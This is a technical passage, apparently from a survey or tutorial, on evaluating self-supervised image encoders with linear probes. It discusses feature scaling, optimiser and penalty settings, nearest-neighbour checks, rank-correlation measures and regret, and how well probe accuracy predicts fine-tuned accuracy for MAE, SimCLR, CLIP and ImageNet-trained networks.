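The encoder trained with green noise loses almost half its accuracy when the probe reads the summary token instead of the patch average. It beats the random-patch encoder by 3.6 points on the patch average but trails it by 10.4 points on the summary token. Which encoder scores highest also depends on what the probe reads. The encoder trained with CAPI's blocks leads by 0.2 points on the patch average, which is too little to mean much, while the one trained with Lowe and colleagues' own blocks leads by 1.5 points on the summary token.

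In their main comparison, Lowe and colleagues report the higher of the two scores. This avoids penalising an encoder for where it stores its information, but I-JEPA has only one score, while others get the better of two. It would be better to choose the vector on validation images and publish both scores.

The probe could also take both vectors joined as input. That doubles the number of features, which can lower accuracy when labels are scarce, as Dubois and colleagues found with their longer vectors. An attentive probe learns how to weight the vectors, which removes the need to choose between them, but it is not a linear probe.

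### Scaling the features

Some encoders produce features with very different sizes from others. The standard remedy is to replace each feature $z_j$ with its z-score,

$$z'_j = \frac{z_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images. Validation and test images must use the same $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$. A batch normalisation layer in front of the classifier does nearly the same thing, except that it estimates the mean and standard deviation from small batches during training.

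Marks and colleagues ran their probes with and without this layer. They found that it made little difference to models such as DINO but greatly raised the scores of others, including SimSiam and MaskFeat, a masked pre-training method. Their supplementary results make it possible to check this for individual encoders. The table shows four ResNet-50 encoders, each pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, and their accuracy on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species:

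| Encoder | ImageNet, raw | ImageNet, scaled | CUB, raw | CUB, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 74.4 | 73.3 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
| SimCLR | 66.9 | 68.1 | 18.9 | 37.1 |
| MoCo v2 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 13.0 | 45.6 |
| SimSiam | 38.1 | 69.2 | 9.6 | 48.6 |

On raw ImageNet features, SimCLR scores almost 29 points higher than SimSiam. After scaling, SimSiam scores 1.1 points higher than SimCLR, and MoCo v2 scores higher than both. On CUB, scaling reverses the order of these three. It also adds 21 points to DINO's score there, so the finding that DINO doesn't need scaling holds for ImageNet but not for this smaller target task.

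The way people train probes offers a likely explanation. Suppose a probe learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of images. For a single image with features $z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $(\hat p - y)z^\top$, where $y$ is a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out the bias and the penalty, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the scores for that image by

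$$\Delta s = -\eta\,(\hat p - y)\,z^\top z = -\eta\,\lVert z\rVert^2(\hat p - y).$$

If the features are a tenth as large, each gradient step changes the probe's outputs a hundredth as much. With the same learning rate and number of steps for every encoder, training may end long before a probe on small features has learned all it could. A small dataset makes this worse because each pass over it contains fewer steps, which is consistent with the larger gains on CUB.

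Scaling the features lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.1 points for DINO and 0.9 points for SwAV, possibly because z-scores give every feature the same variance, which makes a feature that is almost all noise as large as the useful ones. These losses are small beside SimSiam's gain of 31 points, so scaling is the better default.

The same scaling problem can affect fine-tuning, which matters when someone uses fine-tuned accuracy to judge the probe. Without batch normalisation, Marks and colleagues' fine-tuned accuracies on CUB were 63.2% for SimCLR, 55.3% for MoCo v2 and 26.4% for SimSiam. Something probably went wrong in SimSiam's fine-tuning, since its frozen features gave 48.6% with a scaled linear probe. The raw probe ranked the three models in the same order as fine-tuning, but this is therefore weak evidence that it was the better predictor. Marks and colleagues' ImageNet results also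 suggest that scale can hinder fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned SimSiam on 1% of the labels, adding batch normalisation raised its accuracy from 8.5% to 40.2%. They argue that with all the labels and 100 passes over the data, fine-tuning has time to correct the scale by itself.

### Fitting the classifier and choosing the penalty

For target tasks, BYOL fits the classifier with L-BFGS and without image augmentation. L-BFGS is an optimiser that uses the whole training set at every step and estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. It needs no hand-picked learning rate. Because the loss is convex, L-BFGS should reach nearly the same answer from any starting point if it runs until it converges. It also works directly on stored features, which take up about 24 megabytes for the 2,944 Pets photographs.

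The alternative is SGD with augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the images on each pass. The classifier sees more varied examples, which can help when there are few labels, and the procedure is closer to the way people usually fine-tune. However, the features change with the images, so the encoder has to process them again on each pass. SGD also needs a learning rate, a schedule and a number of passes, and settings that suit one encoder may leave the classifier half-trained on another.

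Training many classifiers on the same encoder outputs saves compute. Lowe and colleagues do this for all their ImageNet probes, linear and attentive, and the whole search takes seven to nine hours on one or two GPUs. For a small target task, L-BFGS on stored features is simpler and less error-prone. SGD suits ImageNet better, because the stored features of a ResNet-50 would take up about 10 gigabytes and L-BFGS would have to read them all at every step.

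The remaining setting is the strength of the L2 penalty, $\lambda$. BYOL fits a classifier for each of 45 values, spaced logarithmically from $10^{-6}$ to $10^5$, and keeps the value with the highest validation accuracy. A wide range is useful because the best penalty depends on the size of the features and the number of labels, which vary across encoders and tasks. A single fixed penalty, like the one in FOCUS, saves time but favours encoders whose features suit it. Scaling the features first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

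The same number can mean different penalties in different software. The loss given earlier in terms of $\lambda$ averages the cross-entropy over $n$ images. The Python library scikit-learn instead takes a setting $C$, multiplies it by the sum of the cross-entropies, and adds half the squared size of the weights. The two agree when

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2Cn}.$$

A larger $C$ means a weaker penalty, and adding images while keeping $C$ fixed also weakens the penalty. Anyone who copies a search range from a paper needs to know which convention the paper uses.

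### Refitting, testing and repeating

BYOL's recipe refits the classifier on the training and validation images together after the penalty is chosen. On Pets, this increases the number of labelled photographs by a quarter, from 2,944 to 3,680. If the software takes $C$, keeping it the same makes $\lambda$ 20% smaller, which is less than one step in the search. The z-scores should also be recomputed from the enlarged set. Skipping the refit is acceptable when labels are plentiful, as long as the result isn't compared with scores from encoders whose classifiers were refit.

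The classifier then runs once on the test images. A score of 90% on the 3,669 Pets test images has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so small gaps between scores may not reflect real differences.

Probing an encoder with random weights gives a reference score that helps to show whether the code works. In Grill and colleagues' experiments, a randomly initialised network reached 1.4% on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%. If a pre-trained encoder scores about the same as a random one, its weights probably did not load properly.

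The other reference is a published score for an encoder whose weights are available. Lowe and colleagues used I-JEPA's probing procedure and reproduced the published scores for two very large encoders, one trained with I-JEPA and one with MAE, a masked pre-training method. They had to train two smaller I-JEPA encoders themselves because no official weights existed, and these scored 3.4 to 7.8 points below the published results under the same procedure. Since the probe had reproduced the scores for the large encoders, the shortfall probably comes from the retrained encoders, though they could not find the reason.

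The last step is to repeat the procedure with new random seeds. With SGD, a seed changes the classifier's starting weights, the order of the images and the random crops. With L-BFGS, it changes almost nothing unless it also draws a new split, so identical scores from two runs on the same split do not show how the result would change with other images. Drawing several new splits and using each one for every encoder gives a better estimate of that variation. The spread of the difference between two encoders' scores is then more useful than the spread of either score alone, because a hard split will often lower both.

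Marks and colleagues repeated their runs three times for one model per test and dataset. This gives a rough estimate of the noise with modest extra computation, but three runs are few, and another encoder's scores may vary more. The repeats also don't measure the randomness of pre-training, which would require training the encoder again with another seed.

### Nearest neighbours as a check

Nearest-neighbour classification uses the same frozen features but trains nothing. It stores the vector and label of every training image. For a test image, it finds the $k$ stored vectors closest to the new one, usually by Euclidean distance, and predicts their most common label. The only settings are $k$ and the kind of distance, so it takes little enough compute to run during pre-training. Lowe and colleagues ran it every ten passes, using a tenth of the ImageNet training images.

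A nearest-neighbour classifier has no learning rate or penalty, so the overall scale of the features doesn't affect it. Multiplying every feature by the same number multiplies every distance by that number too, which leaves the nearest neighbours unchanged. Uneven scaling can still matter, because a few large features can dominate the distance. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested nearest neighbours on z-scored features.

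SimSiam shows why it is useful to compare a linear probe with nearest neighbours. On raw ImageNet features, nearest neighbours reached 57.5% and the linear probe 38.1%. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, they reached 69.7% and 7.8%. The features therefore held a lot of information that the linear probe had failed to use. With batch normalisation, the probe's accuracy rose to 69.2% on ImageNet and 83.9% on Caltech-256. Converting the features to z-scores changed nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the probe did badly because of the features' overall scale and not because a few features dominated the rest.

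A nearest-neighbour score can be higher than the linear one even when nothing is wrong. In the earlier four-point example, a nearest-neighbour classifier that has stored all the points gets every one right, which no linear rule can do. On ResNet-50 features, the linear score is usually higher, because a linear classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant features, whereas Euclidean distance counts them all. MoCo v2 reached 20.4% on CUB with nearest neighbours and raw features, and 45.6% with a scaled linear probe. The scores themselves are therefore hard to compare, but on ImageNet the two tests rank models almost identically when the features are scaled. If the rankings are very different, the linear probe's settings are the first thing to check.

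### Signs of a faulty probe

If the best penalty is at the edge of the search range, the true best may lie outside it. The remedy is to extend the range for every encoder and look at the validation accuracy at each value. If accuracy levels off at the weak end, the result is usually harmless. A best value at the strong end is more worrying, because a very strong penalty pushes the weights towards zero and leaves a classifier whose output barely depends on the image. A very strong penalty can come out best when a bug has matched the features with the wrong labels, or when the feature values are very large.

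A large change after scaling, such as SimSiam's 31 points, usually means that the optimiser or the penalty was wrong for the raw features. Using the scaled score is reasonable, but it is still worth checking the learning rate and number of steps. If slow training caused the gap, more steps on the raw features should close much of it. When only one encoder in a comparison changes this much, a ranking based on raw features mostly reflects which encoders' features happened to suit the settings.

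Two encoders sometimes swap ranks when the seed changes. More runs may settle the order if the noise comes from the classifier or the split. If the difference is small compared with the sampling error of the test set, more runs won't help, and it is better to call the result a tie or find more test images.

If an encoder saw test images during pre-training, none of these checks can detect the problem, because the probe itself may be working as intended. The risk is greatest when the encoders being compared were pre-trained on different data. For example, Lowe and colleagues' comparison includes encoders trained on ImageNet alone and others trained on far larger collections, including LAION, which comes from the web. A test photograph could easily be in one collection and not in another.

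How much test images in the pre-training data inflate a score depends on whether they came with labels or captions. Dubois and colleagues measured small encoder generalisation errors on ImageNet, which suggests that training on an image without its label helps only slightly. Training on it with a label or a caption that names the object could help much more. Where the pre-training data are public, the remedy is to search them for copies of the test images, including resized and cropped ones, and to score every encoder again without those images. Where the data are not public, the safest choice is a test set of photographs taken after the encoders' training data were collected.

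## Measuring how well two rankings agree

Running every encoder through the same probe and the same fine-tuning produces two lists of accuracies. Papers usually compare them with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Three kinds are common, and they can give quite different values on the same data. Someone choosing a model also needs to know how much fine-tuned accuracy they lose by taking the one with the best probe score.

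### Three correlations on five models

Here are five invented models, with accuracies in percent:

| Model | Probe accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Probe rank | Fine-tuned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 91 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 85 | 89 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 80 | 92 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 75 | 88 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's $r$ measures how close the models lie to a straight line when you plot one accuracy against the other. If model $i$ has probe accuracy $p_i$ and fine-tuned accuracy $a_i$, and bars mark the means,

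$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2 \sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}}.$$

The mean probe accuracy is 80 and the mean fine-tuned accuracy is 88. The probe accuracies differ from their mean by 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10, and the fine-tuned accuracies differ from theirs by 3, 1, 4, 0 and −8. The products of the paired differences add up to 115, and the squared differences add up to 250 for the probe and 90 for fine-tuning, so $r = 115/\sqrt{250 \times 90} = 115/150 \approx 0.77$.

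Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on the ranks. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The differences are −1, −1, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$.

Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of model pairs that the two lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs. If the probe puts A and B above C, fine-tuning puts them below it, and the other eight pairs agree, then $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. This is the easiest of the three measures to interpret because, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, the share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$, which is 20% in this example. When some models have equal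 scores, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends $\tau_b$, which replaces the denominator with $\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}$, where $n_0$ is the total number of pairs and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two lists.

Researchers disagree about which measure to use. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, point out that a score can rank every model correctly and still have a low $r$ if the relationship is curved. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, prefer $r$ because they think it depends less on which networks are in the study. If several networks perform almost equally well, tiny differences can change their ranks but barely affect $r$.

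Weighted Kendall's $\tau$ gives more weight to pairs that include a model near the top of the fine-tuned ranking. With the usual weights, a pair whose fine-tuned ranks are $s$ and $t$ has weight $1/s + 1/t$. In the example, both wrong pairs involve C, the best model, so the weighted $\tau$ is only 0.38.

### Accuracies near 100%

A rise in accuracy from 50% to 51% removes one error in 50, while a rise from 98% to 99% removes half of all errors. Pearson's $r$ and ordinary averages treat the two as equal. Kornblith and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy $p$, written as a fraction, to its logit:

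$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit of an accuracy is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so adding $\Delta$ to the logit multiplies the odds by $e^\Delta$. An increase in accuracy from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the logit, while an increase from 50% to 51% adds 0.04.

The logit transform never changes the order of models on a single dataset, so it doesn't affect Spearman's $\rho$ or Kendall's $\tau$ there. It can change their order when scores are averaged across datasets. For example, a model with 99% accuracy on one dataset and 50% on another has the same mean accuracy as a model with 98% and 51%, but a clearly higher mean logit.

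The transform also magnifies noise as accuracy approaches 100%. On the Pets test set, sampling error in the logit is about three times as large at 99% accuracy as at 90%. At 100%, the logit is infinite.

### What an average over datasets hides

Kornblith and colleagues trained 16 networks on ImageNet's labels, then probed and fine-tuned each one on 12 other datasets. Computed from their published results, Spearman's $\rho$ between probe and fine-tuned accuracy is 0.96 when each network's accuracies are first averaged over the 12 datasets. On single datasets, it ranges from 0.61 on Flowers, a set of 102 flower species, to 0.97 on VOC07.

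Averaging raises the correlation because a network that does unusually well on flowers may do unusually badly on cars, and these differences cancel out. The average is the right figure for someone who wants one encoder for many tasks. Correlations on individual datasets range from 0.61 to 0.97, and someone with a single task doesn't know in advance where their dataset falls.

A high correlation on every dataset can also be misleading if the same models always rank highest. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined a common test for quick scores that predict fine-tuned accuracy without fine-tuning. The test uses 11 networks, many of them larger and smaller versions of the same design. The best of six published scores had an average weighted $\tau$ of 0.57 over six datasets. A single ranking based mainly on model size, used for every dataset, reached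 0.91.

Singh and colleagues designed the list to exploit the pattern in this test, so it might do worse on others. The list still shows why a correlation should be compared with a baseline. If a probe ranks models no better than their size does, it adds nothing specific to the task. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions, the weighted $\tau$ of every score fell below 0.6 on every dataset except Pets and DTD, a set of textures.

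### What the first choice costs

Someone who will fine-tune only one model doesn't care whether the probe puts the seventh and eighth in the right order. The loss from the probe's first choice is

$$L = \max_i a_i - a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i p_i,$$

the best fine-tuned accuracy minus that of the model with the highest probe accuracy. In the five-model example, the probe picks A, which reaches 91%, while C reaches 92%, so the loss is one point. If C reached 97% instead, all the ranks would stay the same, and so would $\rho$ and $\tau$, but the loss would be six points.

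Renggli, Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, call this loss regret and argue that it suits model selection better than a correlation. A probe that orders the models perfectly has zero regret, but a probe can also have zero regret without ordering them perfectly. If all the models fine-tune equally well, no score can correlate with the result, but every choice has zero regret. They also define regret for fine-tuning the probe's top two or three models and keeping the best, as the amount by which that model falls short of the best one available. In the example, the top three include C, so fine-tuning them would bring the regret to zero.

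Correlation and loss come apart in Kornblith and colleagues' results too:

| Dataset | Spearman's $\rho$ | Probe's first choice, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 0.97 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 0.2 |
| Pets | 0.89 | 93.3 | 94.5 | 1.2 |
| DTD | 0.76 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 2.7 |
| Flowers | 0.61 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 0.6 |

Flowers has the lowest correlation of the 12 datasets, but choosing the network by probe accuracy loses only 0.6 points there, because all 16 networks fine-tune to between 96.6% and 98.5%. DTD has a higher correlation but a much larger loss. To compare easy and hard datasets, Renggli and colleagues divide the loss by the chosen model's error rate. By that measure Pets is worse than DTD, because choosing the best network would have removed 18% of the errors on Pets and 11% on DTD.

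Renggli and colleagues tested the linear probe on a more varied set of 46 models and 19 tasks, with 1,000 labelled images per task. The model with the highest probe accuracy was also the best after fine-tuning on six tasks, including Pets. On another task, the best fine-tuned model ranked 45th by probe accuracy. Counting how often the top models match is a harsh measure, since a miss by 0.1 points counts as much as a miss by ten.

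The choice of measure can determine which method looks best. Agostinelli and colleagues compared five quick scores in several hundred thousand combinations of image classification networks, target datasets and measures. N-LEEP won 80% to 93% of the comparisons that used $r$, $\tau$ or weighted $\tau$. When the measure was only the accuracy of the model each score ranked first, N-LEEP won 30% and LogME won 53%. In *LEAD* (2025), two scores have the same $\tau$ of 0.455 on Caltech, an object-recognition dataset, but one ranks the best model first, while the other's top-ranked model has 1% lower accuracy in relative terms.

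The loss depends on just two models, so a small change in either list can alter it a lot. *PACTran* (2022) cites earlier work that found Kendall's $\tau$ more stable than measures based on the top few models. The loss is most informative when averaged over many datasets or many subsets of the models.

### Nineteen versions of one encoder

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced MAE, a form of masked pre-training in which a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the hidden patches. They varied one setting at a time and measured ImageNet accuracy with both a linear probe and fine-tuning. From the 19 distinct settings in their table, all with the same large vision transformer as the encoder, they conclude that the two accuracies are "largely uncorrelated".

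The table below lists all 19, ordered by probe accuracy. The default hides a random 75% of the patches, reconstructs raw pixels, and uses a decoder with 8 blocks and a width of 512.

| Setting | Probe | Fine-tuned | Setting | Probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct normalised pixels | 73.9 | 85.4 | Reconstruct tokens from another network | 71.6 | 85.3 |
| Default | 73.5 | 84.9 | Decoder width 256 | 71.3 | 84.8 |
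| Decoder with 12 blocks | 73.3 | 84.4 | Decoder with 2 blocks | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Decoder width 768 | 73.1 | 84.4 | Decoder width 128 | 69.1 | 84.9 |
| Decoder width 1,024 | 73.1 | 84.3 | Hide patches in a grid, 75% | 66.0 | 84.0 |
| Crops of fixed size | 73.1 | 84.7 | No augmentation | 65.7 | 84.0 |
| Reconstruct main components of patches | 72.3 | 84.6 | Decoder with 1 block | 65.5 | 84.8 |
| Hide large blocks, 50% | 72.3 | 83.9 | Hide large blocks, 75% | 63.9 | 82.8 |
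| Decoder with 4 blocks | 71.9 | 84.9 | Placeholders for hidden patches in encoder | 59.6 | 84.2 |
| Crops plus colour changes | 71.9 | 84.3 | | | |

He and colleagues don't give a correlation, but these are the values calculated from their table:

| Measure | All 19 settings | Without large blocks at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's $r$ | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Kendall's $\tau_b$ | 0.24 | 0.16 |

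"Largely uncorrelated" is therefore a little too strong for the full table, though the relationship is weak. It also depends heavily on one encoder, the one pre-trained by hiding large blocks that cover 75% of the image. That encoder has the worst fine-tuned accuracy by more than a point and the second-worst probe accuracy, and it alone contributes half of the numerator of $r$. Using ranks reduces its influence but doesn't remove it.

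Adding one very weak encoder to the table could make the correlation much higher. Suppose a twentieth encoder scored 30% on the probe and 75% after fine-tuning. Pearson's $r$ would jump from 0.50 to 0.94, and Spearman's $\rho$ would rise from 0.35 to 0.44, but the probe would be no better at ordering the original 19. A study that includes a few very weak encoders can therefore report a high $r$ even if probe accuracy doesn't predict how the good ones rank after fine-tuning.

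A narrow range of fine-tuned scores causes the opposite problem. When real differences are small, random variation between training runs accounts for more of the spread in scores and pulls the correlation towards zero. The probe accuracies span 14.3 points, but the fine-tuned ones span only 2.6, or 1.5 without the worst setting. Going from one decoder block to eight adds 8 points to probe accuracy and 0.1 to fine-tuned accuracy.

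But noise probably isn't the main reason for the low correlation here. If fine-tuned accuracy varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, noise would account for about a fifth of the variance among the 18 remaining settings. Removing it would raise $r$ only from 0.35 to about 0.40.

Nineteen models are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts $r$ to

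$$z = \tfrac12 \log\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For the full table this gives a 95% interval for $r$ from 0.05 to 0.78. Without the worst setting, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.70. For the five invented models, whose $r$ was 0.77, it runs from −0.36 to 0.98. Even these intervals may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes a random sample of models, whereas He and colleagues made 18 changes to a single default. The results also come from one pre-training method, so they can't settle how the probe compares MAE with encoders trained in other ways, such as MoCo v3.

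Some of the 171 pairs of settings have fine-tuned accuracies too close to rank reliably. In another comparison, He and colleagues treat gaps of up to 0.2 points as statistically insignificant, and Singh and colleagues warn that differences in fine-tuning alone can produce a gap of that size. In 42 of the pairs, the fine-tuned accuracies differ by no more than 0.2 points. Excluding exact ties in either list, the probe orders 16 of these close pairs correctly and 15 incorrectly, about what chance would give. It orders 82 of the remaining pairs correctly and 43 incorrectly, so even if the close pairs are counted as ties, the probe gets about a third of the larger differences wrong.

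*STRABLE* (2026) derives how well the rankings from two independent benchmarks should agree as both add datasets. With many datasets, the remaining disagreement depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart.

Even so, of the 19 settings, the one with the highest probe accuracy, reconstructing normalised pixels, also has the highest fine-tuned accuracy. A setting chosen at random would be 0.9 points lower on average after fine-tuning. This result also depends on one encoder. Without it, the default would have the highest probe accuracy, but its fine-tuned accuracy of 84.9% is below the 85.3% from reconstructing tokens.

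## Comparing models trained by the same method

Linear-probe accuracy poorly predicted how the 19 versions of MAE ranked after fine-tuning, although all were pre-trained by the same method. In other families of models, it predicts the ranking almost perfectly. How well it does so seems to depend on how the models in a family differ. A larger network or longer training tends to improve the whole encoder, so probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy rise together. Other training settings mostly change the last layers, which determine the features the probe uses, but fine-tuning largely rewrites those layers.

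### Larger networks and longer training

Chen and colleagues found the nearly straight line for SimCLR encoders by varying only the length of training. They also compared a ResNet-50 with versions two and four times as wide. The three networks reached probe accuracies of 70.0%, 74.4% and 76.8% on ImageNet, and 76.0%, 79.1% and 80.4% after fine-tuning on all the ImageNet labels.

Three networks are too few to say much about a ranking. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, trained 13 with an improved method, SimCLRv2. The networks had 50, 101 or 152 layers and came in several widths, and some used selective kernels, a mechanism that lets a network reweight its channels for each image. The paper reports a linear relationship between probe and fine-tuned accuracy without giving a coefficient. These values are calculated from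 its published accuracies:

| ImageNet labels used for fine-tuning | Pearson's $r$ | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 78 | Fine-tuned points per probe point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.997 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0.990 | 3 | 0.8 |

The last column is the slope of the best-fitting line. A network that leads by one point on the probe leads by about two points after fine-tuning with 1% of the labels, and by 0.8 points after fine-tuning with all of them. The probe always used all the labels, so the steep slope at 1% probably reflects how much better the large networks learn from few examples.

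Network size alone ranks the models fairly well. Ranking the 13 networks by parameter count puts eight pairs in the wrong order when fine-tuning uses all the labels, compared with three for the probe. The probe does add information, since its accuracy reflects that selective kernels help more than their extra parameters would suggest. But because the models differ so much in size, the correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence for the probe than it appears.

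### The projection head

SimCLR's projection head does the same job as BYOL's projector. It turns the 2,048 features $h$ into a shorter vector $z = g(h)$, usually with 128 numbers, so that pre-training can drop details such as colour from $z$ while leaving them in $h$. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding rotation and noise to the changes used in pre-training, then training small nonlinear classifiers to tell how an image had changed from either $h$ or a $z$ of the same length. Classifiers using $h$ identified which of four rotations had been applied with 67.6% accuracy, compared with 25.6% using $z$ and 25% by guessing. For telling noisy images from clean ones, the figures were 99.5%, 59.6% and 50%.

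A linear probe on the encoder's output $h$ was more than 10 points more accurate than one on the head's output $z$. Compared with pre-training with a nonlinear head, using a linear head lowered the accuracy of a probe on $h$ by about 3 points, and using no head lowered it by more than 10. The head therefore affects how encoders rank, even though it isn't part of the probed encoder.

SimCLRv2 has a three-layer head, one layer deeper than SimCLR's. When labels are scarce, Chen and colleagues keep the head's first layer as an extra pre-trained layer of the encoder and fine-tune it with the rest. This helps small networks most. With 1% of the labels, it improved accuracy by up to 14% in relative terms over SimCLR's two-layer setup.

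They found that probe accuracy correlated more strongly with fine-tuned accuracy when fine-tuning started from this middle layer than from the head's input. This is a little surprising, because the probe used the head's input in both cases, and they don't explain it. The values in the table therefore mix the effect of the number of labels with the effect of the starting layer, since the fine-tuning runs with 1% and 10% of the labels kept the extra layer and those with all the labels did not.

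### Scale and training data in CLIP encoders

Cherti and colleagues trained open versions of CLIP at several scales on LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. Among models trained on the same data, the linear probe's error fell along a straight line against training compute on logarithmic axes. They also fine-tuned some of these encoders on ImageNet, along with the original CLIP encoders, which OpenAI had trained on a private collection called WIT. In the table, B, L and H are increasing sizes of vision transformer, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

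| Encoder | Pre-training data | Probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | WIT | 75.61 | 81.93 |
| B/32 | LAION-2B | 76.93 | 82.58 |
| B/16 | WIT | 79.82 | 85.28 |
| L/14 | LAION-2B | 83.46 | 87.30 |
| L/14 | WIT | 84.39 | 87.85 |
| H/14 | LAION-2B | 84.85 | 87.59 |

The three WIT encoders rank in the same order on linear-probe accuracy as on fine-tuned accuracy, and so do the three LAION encoders. The only reversal is between the two collections, where the H/14 encoder from LAION leads the smaller L/14 from WIT by 0.46 points on the probe but trails it by 0.26 points after fine-tuning. Both gaps are small and could easily be noise.

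A larger comparison gives a similar result. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders on eight tasks at once, including car models, textures, satellite images and house numbers. Judged against each encoder's average accuracy on the eight tasks, the ImageNet probe misorders only one of 24 pairs when both encoders learned from the same collection. When one learned from WIT and the other from LAION, it misorders four of 21, each time ranking the WIT encoder too high. Cherti and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's selection of images made WIT more similar to ImageNet. If so, a probe on ImageNet labels would overstate how well the WIT encoders perform on other tasks. The probe can therefore misrank models trained by the same method if their training data differ.

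Two studies of newer encoders test related questions, but neither ranks current encoders by fine-tuned accuracy. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compares image encoders as front ends for language models that answer questions about pictures and locate objects in them. The encoders' linear-probe scores only partly explained how well they performed in that role. Mehri and Schütze, who compared tasks within each language model, repeated fine-tuning three times on 17 relations. The average correlation over ten models was 0.86 or 0.87 each time, so their result doesn't depend on a single run.

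### Sixteen networks trained alike

Kornblith and colleagues probed and fine-tuned 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets. The networks ranged from small MobileNets to the large NASNet-A, and all were trained on ImageNet with the same settings. Across the networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average probe accuracy on the 12 datasets and 0.96 with average fine-tuned accuracy.

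ImageNet accuracy here means the supervised network's own accuracy, using the output layer it learned during pre-training. It is related to the accuracy of a linear probe on features learned without labels, because the output layer is also a linear classifier on the final features. However, supervised pre-training shapes those features specifically for ImageNet's classes.

This score ranked the networks by fine-tuned performance about as well as probes on the target tasks did. Its Spearman correlation with average fine-tuned accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.96 for the averaged target probes. Someone choosing one of these networks for general use would have gained little from running probes.

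Part of the ranking reflects the design of the networks rather than what they learned from ImageNet. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same architectures from random weights on each dataset, ImageNet accuracy still had a correlation of 0.55 with the results. The correlation was 0.86 on the five larger datasets, but only 0.29 and not statistically significant on the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples.

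The strong correlation for fine-tuning also depends on the networks being trained by similar methods. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* found a Spearman correlation of only 0.74 across 40 models with a mix of supervised and self-supervised pre-training.

### Four settings that upset the ranking

Kornblith and colleagues first tested publicly available versions of these networks. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average probe accuracy on the other datasets was only 0.37, which was not statistically significant. A ResNet-152 with 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet had the best frozen features for the other datasets, ahead of NASNet-A Large, which reached 82.7% on ImageNet.

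Kornblith and colleagues traced the problem to four choices in the way people trained Inception networks, which several other designs had copied:

- Leaving out batch normalisation's scale parameter, a learned number that multiplies each standardised channel.
- Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below one and to share the rest among all the classes.
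- Dropout, which randomly sets some of the final features to zero during training so that the output layer can't rely too much on any of them.
- An auxiliary head, an extra classifier attached to a middle layer during training.

Together, these training choices changed ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point or less. But switching from the usual Inception settings to the best ones changed average probe accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as switching from the worst network to the best. A difference in probe accuracy between two downloaded networks may therefore reflect their training settings more than their architectures.

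The settings mattered much less after fine-tuning. In tests on two Inception networks, restoring the scale parameter and removing label smoothing still helped somewhat. Dropout and the auxiliary head sometimes improved the results, but only if fine-tuning used them too. They may have reduced overfitting during fine-tuning without improving the pre-trained weights.

### How label smoothing discards detail

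Suppose there are $K$ classes and the smoothing strength is $\alpha$. Label smoothing replaces the usual target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with

$$t'_k = (1-\alpha)t_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the score for class $k$ is $\hat p_k - t'_k$, so these gradients are all zero only when every predicted probability equals its target. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for every other class.

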